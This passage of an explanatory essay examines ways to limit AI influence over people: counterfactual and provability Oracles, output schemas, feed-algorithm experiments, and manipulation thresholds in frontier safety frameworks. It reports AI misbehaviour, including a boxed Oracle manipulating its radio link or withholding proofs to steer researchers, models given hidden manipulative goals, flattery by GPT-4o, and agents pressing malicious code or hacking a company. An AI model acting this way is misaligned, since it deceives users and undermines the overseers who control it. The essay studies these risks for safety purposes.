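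The paper also suggests asking only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, then thoroughly checking a random sample of the answers. Fixed formats make this checking easier, because a yes-or-no answer is much easier to mark than an essay. But a sample, like a small trial with users, can easily miss rare failures. An Oracle that lied once in 10,000 answers would pass 1,000 random checks about 90% of the time, and one lie is enough to cause harm in a case like the dam's.

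### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

A short list is no use to someone who needs a long answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can give answers of any length, because it is supposed to have no reason to manipulate anyone. It works as follows:

1. A user asks about something that people can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The Oracle answers, and a random device decides whether anyone will see the answer.
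3. Usually, people do see it. Before they read it, the developer shuts the Oracle down with a reward of zero, whatever it answered.
4. Occasionally, the device hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system records the answer, waits for the true result and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.

The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so an answer that persuaded someone to release the Oracle would earn nothing.

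The reward for accuracy must also give the Oracle a reason to report its true expectation. A proper scoring rule does this. It is a reward *S*(*F*, *o*) for forecasting *o* when the result is *F*, whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The most familiar example subtracts the squared error. If the forecast has no effect on the result, the expected squared error is

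$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F-o)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(F) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F]-o\big)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, so it does best by making the last term zero. If profit will be either 4 or 8 with equal probability, the best forecast is 6, with an average squared error of 4. A forecast of 8 would double that error.

Let *E* be the event that the forecast is erased, and let *I*<sub>E</sub> equal 1 if *E* happens and 0 otherwise. The full reward is *I*<sub>E</sub>*S*(*F*, *o*), and the Oracle's best answer is 𝔼[*F* | *E*], the result to expect if nobody reads the forecast.

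### The company that lived up to its forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, each company makes a fixed profit. When the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast.

Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The counterfactual Oracle forecasts 6, people read this, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast is 1.8 too low, although it correctly answered the question the Oracle was given, which was what the company would make if nobody saw the forecast.

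Now suppose the developer rewards accuracy after publication instead. The best forecast is then the one that makes itself come true:

$$o = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6\,o \quad\Rightarrow\quad o = 10.5$$

The forecaster announces 10.5, the company makes 10.5, and the forecaster gets a perfect score. This forecast is performatively stable, like the traffic app's forecast of 20 minutes. A forecaster with the same incentive could also start a bank run by predicting one.

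In the experiment, a small neural network learned only from the erased cases. As intended, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want answers that help prevent them. A good forecast should therefore sometimes turn out wrong. If an Oracle forecasts 1,000 deaths in a flood and the town builds a wall that saves everyone, a reward for accuracy after publication would penalise the Oracle, but a counterfactual Oracle would not be penalised.

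### What the counterfactual Oracle costs

Each erasure wastes an answer that somebody wanted. If the device hides one answer in 100, the Oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 results. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by erasing answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users see every real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users of the original design against asking again when an answer disappears. If the first Oracle predicts that people will put the same question to a second one, its best forecast must account for the effect of the second Oracle's answer, so it no longer describes a world without forecasts.

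Somebody must also measure the real answer to the question even when nobody has seen the forecast. An Oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment even when the forecast is erased. This requirement rules out most of what people ask a chatbot. If someone asks for help with a letter to an estranged sister, nobody can specify a measurement that shows whether the letter is good.

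Both designs also assume that the Oracle chooses the answer with the highest expected reward. A developer can't assume this of a language model. Rewards shaped the model's habits during training, but it normally gets no reward when it answers a user, and it may have learned habits that its developers didn't intend.

The counterfactual design removes one reason for an Oracle to choose an answer that influences people, but even if the design works perfectly, the Oracle's answers are no less influential. The company made 7.8 instead of 6 because investors read an honest forecast and acted on it.

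### One checked bit

Yudkowsky wrote an imagined dialogue that takes the search for a safe format about as far as it can go. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he suggests that it might use its own circuits to manipulate the radio signal. She limits its answers to a few bits, then fixes the response time after he points out that timing could also carry information. She then proposes asking it which of two policies is better. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, since a hostile AI would pick the policy that suited it.

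Alice's last proposal is the provability oracle. People choose a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for most of mathematics. A simple program checks the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and is then destroyed with thermite. Nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

The answer to which policy is better is also only one bit, but the AI can give either answer. With the provability oracle, it can't produce a 1 unless a valid proof exists, so its only choice is whether to withhold a proof it could have given. An AI might do that to steer researchers towards other questions. A 0 therefore means only that no proof arrived, not that the statement is false.

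All of this depends on the checking program working correctly. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues for building narrow mathematical oracles, but warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in them to manipulate the user. If a bug lets the program accept an invalid proof, the AI can choose between 0 and 1 again, and people will trust the result because they think a program has checked it.

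### Is the provability oracle useless?

Bob accepts that the design is probably safe but complains that it is now useless. He works in AI safety, where researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of the work is thinking up the theorem. He guesses that if his institute had always had the machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his own would be perhaps a month ahead. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, but Bob objects that this would give it a wide choice of what to tell people and a chance to influence how they design future AI.

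Bob judges the machine by whether it could protect the world from a hostile AI that someone else builds, and a list of true theorems probably couldn't. By most other standards, a machine that advanced some fields of mathematics by decades would be among the most useful ever built. Bob's complaint matters much less for an ordinary product, which only needs to help its users.

Checked answers can also be useful outside pure mathematics. An engineer can specify exactly what a program or circuit must do and ask for a proof that a given design does it. The engineer can also get the design from the AI without letting the AI choose it. Suppose the engineer asks for the shortest design that meets the specification and, if there are several, the first in alphabetical order. Only one answer is correct. If the design is 1,000 bits long, the engineer can learn it through about 1,000 yes-or-no questions,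 such as whether it begins with a 0. As long as a program can verify every yes and every no, the AI conveys 1,000 bits without choosing any of them.

The number of bits in an answer overstates the danger when somebody can check the answer. A better measure is the number of bits the AI is free to choose. If mathematics completely determines a long answer, the AI has less room to steer people with it than with a single "yes" that nobody checks.

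Verifying the answers can be hard, though. The program can verify that a suitable design exists by inspecting one, but it may need a far longer argument to verify that none exists. The specification can also be wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that returns a list in order, but forgets to require that the list keep the same items. The programmer may receive a program that returns an empty list, with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

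Users may not be satisfied with a single bit either. A mathematician usually wants to read a proof to find out why a theorem is true. Showing the proof makes the answer much more useful, but an AI can prove most theorems in many ways, so it regains some choice over what people read.

### Forms for software to read

Fixed formats are already common, mostly because they are convenient. When a model's answer goes to another program, the developer often supplies a schema, which describes the fields the answer must contain and the values each may take. Software can enforce the schema while the model writes by blocking any next word or symbol that would break it.

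Suppose a shop uses a model to sort complaints. The schema has a category with eight options, an urgency from 1 to 5, and a yes or no for a refund. That allows 80 possible answers, or about 6.3 bits, and an employee could review all of them in a few minutes. Adding a 50-word field for the reason would let the answer carry 165 to 360 bits more, which effectively makes it free text again. Even a field for an eight-digit account number adds almost 27 bits.

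A schema controls the form of an answer but not whether it is right. A refund for a customer who never bought anything still fits the schema. Software also tends to act on a valid answer immediately, whereas a person might have questioned it. If the shop handles 10,000 complaints a day, the model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions about refunds. The system's designer can reduce the risk by capping the size of refunds and checking them against sales records, as Anthropic did with prices in its office shop.

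Products for people often restrict the user's input instead of the model's answers. The structured Stories that Character.AI promoted to teenagers in place of open-ended chats may be an example. A menu limits what the reader can choose, but it doesn't by itself shorten or standardise what the model writes between choices.

### A feed that writes nothing

Social media feed algorithms may be the most widely used systems that influence people without writing anything. They choose which existing posts a user sees, and in what order. This format seems fixed, but it still allows a huge number of possible outputs. Choosing and ordering 100 posts from 1,000 candidates takes about 990 bits, roughly as much as the lower estimate for a 294-word reply. The posts themselves haven't all been vetted by the company, either.

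Large experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this power of selection affects people's politics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 American election. They replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes didn't change significantly over three months.

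Another experiment from the same election had a similar result. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the amount of content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This did not detectably change any of eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed algorithm during the election study, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the usual feed. This makes it harder to conclude that the ordinary algorithm has no effect.

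*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result by testing the switch in both directions. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so being assigned the algorithmic one was a change for them.

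| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought investigating Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

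The posts in each feed help explain the direction of the shift. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed (27% compared with 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% compared with 27%). It also favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. Users who switched to it began following conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those accounts' posts after switching back. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

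This may also explain the results from Facebook and Instagram. Long-time users had already chosen whom to follow with an algorithm's help, so a chronological feed would still show them many of the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues can't be sure this is the whole explanation. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed may have been unusually easy to influence. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't measure everything. The conservative direction may also be specific to X in 2023.

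*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a more immediate effect. Posts that an algorithm picked to attract engagement left users feeling warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological feed did. It is unclear whether these feelings last. The paper also notes that ranking may lead people to write the kind of post the algorithm promotes, an effect that experiments on individual users can't detect. In that case the list of available answers changes too, even though the algorithm writes nothing.

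The results from X suggest that switching off a system with a fixed format can be a poor test of its influence. A company that switched off its algorithm for seven weeks to measure its influence would have found almost none, because the algorithm had already affected which accounts users followed, and that part of its influence remained.

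## Can developers set safety thresholds for harm that passes through people?

A developer that can't vet every answer could decide in advance how much influence over people is too much, test each new model for it, and hold back any model that exceeds the limit. AI companies already do something similar for other risks, in published policies usually called safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the first three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The threats they cover include biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

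A threshold in such a framework has three parts: a named capability, a test for it, and measures that apply once a model has it. In Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking, for example, the capability is giving attackers enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. That put it over an "alert threshold", a lower mark meant to give warning before a model reaches the real one. The model completed none of the 13 more realistic challenges that Google DeepMind tried next. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold itself, but kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

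Testing whether an AI system can manipulate people requires human subjects, and researchers can't let them come to serious harm. Hacking is easier to test because a hacking challenge has a definite solution and needs no victim.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the top level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in the second version (April 2025), which tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

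OpenAI explained the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company decided that persuasion didn't qualify and would deal with it through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

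Persuasion most clearly fails the last condition, because false beliefs usually take time to spread and can be corrected, as when GPT-4o retracted its own false claims about conspiracy theories. This reasoning fits the worst cases much less well than the typical ones, because nobody can undo a suicide, and money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back.

Experts disagreed about the new framework, and Fortune (2025) reports that some critics specifically objected to the removal of persuasion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not hope to cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that a developer should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. Today's models are nowhere near able to convince almost anyone of anything. That makes the Critical level less urgent, but it doesn't answer his point about early tracking, because OpenAI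 would need to keep measuring persuasion to know whether models were getting closer.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it was strengthening its safeguards because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* describes closer monitoring and protections against cyberattacks. Nothing so far suggests that the rewrite will bring persuasion back.

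OpenAI did revise its Model Spec that October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, one of the document's five core values is now human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. A statement of values can improve how a model treats people, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to holding back a model that influences them too much.

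### European rules put manipulation back on the list

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. To comply with this code and a California law, OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion.

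OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, with examples of each. It has no tiers for manipulation, and says its approach there is still exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand, particularly against influence operations. This is reasonable, because the same political essay could be a student's homework or the text for 10,000 fake accounts. Investigators can tell which it is when they see the accounts, but people testing the model before release have no accounts to look at.

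The EU's binding AI Act is narrower in one respect, since it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator can apply that standard after harm has occurred, but it is of little use in an experiment. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) that deliberately harming participants would be indefensible, so they also count attempts at manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or false promises, whether or not they succeed.

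### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps this definition but still calls it exploratory.

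Before releasing a model that reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also recommends protecting the model's weights against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It decided against stricter security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI gave much the same reasons for not tracking persuasion at all.

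Reaching the threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. When judging the remaining risk, Google DeepMind may consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little danger. Each release might pass that test even as total manipulation grew. If every company reasoned this way, the one with the weakest safeguards would set the standard for the rest.

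### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

The main test of Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 involved 610 British participants recruited online. Some talked to a model instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The researchers measured opinions before and after, and then whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

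They compared the two groups using an odds ratio. If a share *p*<sub>AI</sub> of the people who talked to the model changed their minds, and a share *p*<sub>cards</sub> of those who read the cards did, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{cards}}/(1-p_{\text{cards}})}$$

If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second sign a petition, the odds ratio is 2. A rise from 1% to 2% also gives a ratio of about 2, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many people the model affected.

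Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind reports that the results were not close to the alert threshold. Its description of the test doesn't include the effect size needed to reach that threshold, so outsiders can't judge how cautious the threshold is.

A test of this size can also miss moderate improvements. If 40% of 421 people changed their minds after talking to one model, and 46% of another 421 did after talking to its successor, the difference would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). Several such improvements could add up to a large change. The comparison with flashcards would eventually reveal this if the researchers kept using the same cards.

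### One score is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, extended the test of Gemini 3 Pro to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Besides public policy, participants discussed how to divide an investment between two fictitious funds or which of two fictitious food supplements to choose. The researchers gave some copies of the model a hidden goal and told them to use manipulative techniques. They gave other copies the hidden goal but told them not to deceive anyone.

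The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In the health experiments, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read flashcards. The health flashcards worked unusually well, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. A model's score therefore depends partly on how good the cards are. The results for India differed from those for Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests one subject in one country can't assume that a model is below the threshold for other subjects or countries.

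The study also undermines an easier test, which is to count manipulative phrases. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were usually about equally effective, and appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's beliefs. Counting manipulative phrases is worthwhile if the aim is to stop models from treating people badly, but the count is a poor guide to how much influence the models have.

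xAI, the developer of the Grok models, tests manipulation without any people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a game in which the model has 15 turns to get another model to say a codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and the older Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk, though it also calls the game particularly simple. Grok 4's result shows why that conclusion is weak. The same model substantially raised real people's belief in conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to promote them.

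### What the Gemini test would have caught

The effects and incidents described in earlier sections offer a rough check on the 610-person test.

| Known case | Would the test have picked it up? |
|---|---|
| Models told to argue about British policies changed people's opinions | Yes, it measures almost the same thing |
| GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories when told to | Probably, if the topics had included conspiracy theories |
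| The April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users | No, because the model in the test argues for an assigned position |
| Claude managed users' love lives over 50 or more exchanges | No, because participants have one conversation on a set topic |
| Mythos 5 pressed a programmer to accept malicious code | No, because participants have no strong reason to refuse |

The test is good at detecting a model that can argue people into things. It misses the cases in which the model agreed with people or did what they asked, which took no unusual persuasive skill. The flattering GPT-4o might have scored lower than a franker model, because a flattering model gives in when a user disagrees.

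A capability threshold also doesn't measure how willing a model is to manipulate people. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for harmful persuasion, while the latest GPT and Claude models almost never did. Google DeepMind, the company with a formal manipulation threshold, therefore had the most compliant model, and a company that had abandoned its threshold did much better. Three companies are too few to show that thresholds make no difference, but a model can stay below Google DeepMind's threshold and still help anyone who asks it for harmful persuasion.

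### Does a threshold need a complete list of harms?

One argument against thresholds is that they depend on developers foreseeing how harm could happen. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out which capabilities a model would need to cause harm that way. Nobody has a complete list of the paths that pass through people, so a model below every threshold could still cause a disaster by an unlisted path.

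Defenders can reply that a threshold doesn't require a list of every way harm could happen. Speed limits reduce deaths because speed makes most crashes worse, even though nobody has listed every possible crash. If persuasive power makes mass manipulation worse in the same way, a developer can measure it without predicting each campaign. This approach works well for deliberate, large-scale persuasion, but poorly for delusions and dependence, where a model can do harm without being persuasive.

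Thresholds may also miss harm that is large only in total. The severe harms in OpenAI's governance framework include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million users contributed to one extra death a year for every ten million of them. It would contribute to 80 deaths a year, but each would be a separate incident far below either limit.

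### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can find harms that are too rare for a laboratory test. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a test group of 610 users would include only about one person with heightened emotional attachment to the model. Developers have begun to look for such harms. OpenAI counted users who were in distress or emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and Anthropic's researchers studied disempowerment.

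These published studies don't show how often either company repeats the measurements or what result would make it act. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. The post is mainly about monitors that look for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. Such a monitor may catch an agent planning a cyberattack, but it could easily fail to flag a chatbot that is politely writing someone's fiftieth message to an ex-partner.

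A developer could turn monitoring into a threshold by choosing a limit in advance. Anthropic's researchers found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If conversations were independent and the true rate stayed the same, the counts from two weekly samples of that size would typically differ by a few dozen, so a rise of 20%, or about 230 cases, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The developer could commit to restoring the previous version if the rate rose that much after an update, unless it could show that something else, such as a frightening news story, was responsible. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's sets such a limit for manipulation.

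The limit would apply to something the monitor can count, so the developer wouldn't need to know how each harm happens. But the developer would still need to know what to look for, and some users would be harmed before the counts changed. Restoring the old version would also take time, as it did after the GPT-4o update.

Monitoring also requires the developer to keep control of the model. Google DeepMind's framework allows publishing a model's weights if the benefits outweigh the risks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see the conversations or restore an earlier version. Testing before release is therefore the developer's last chance to find problems it can still act on.
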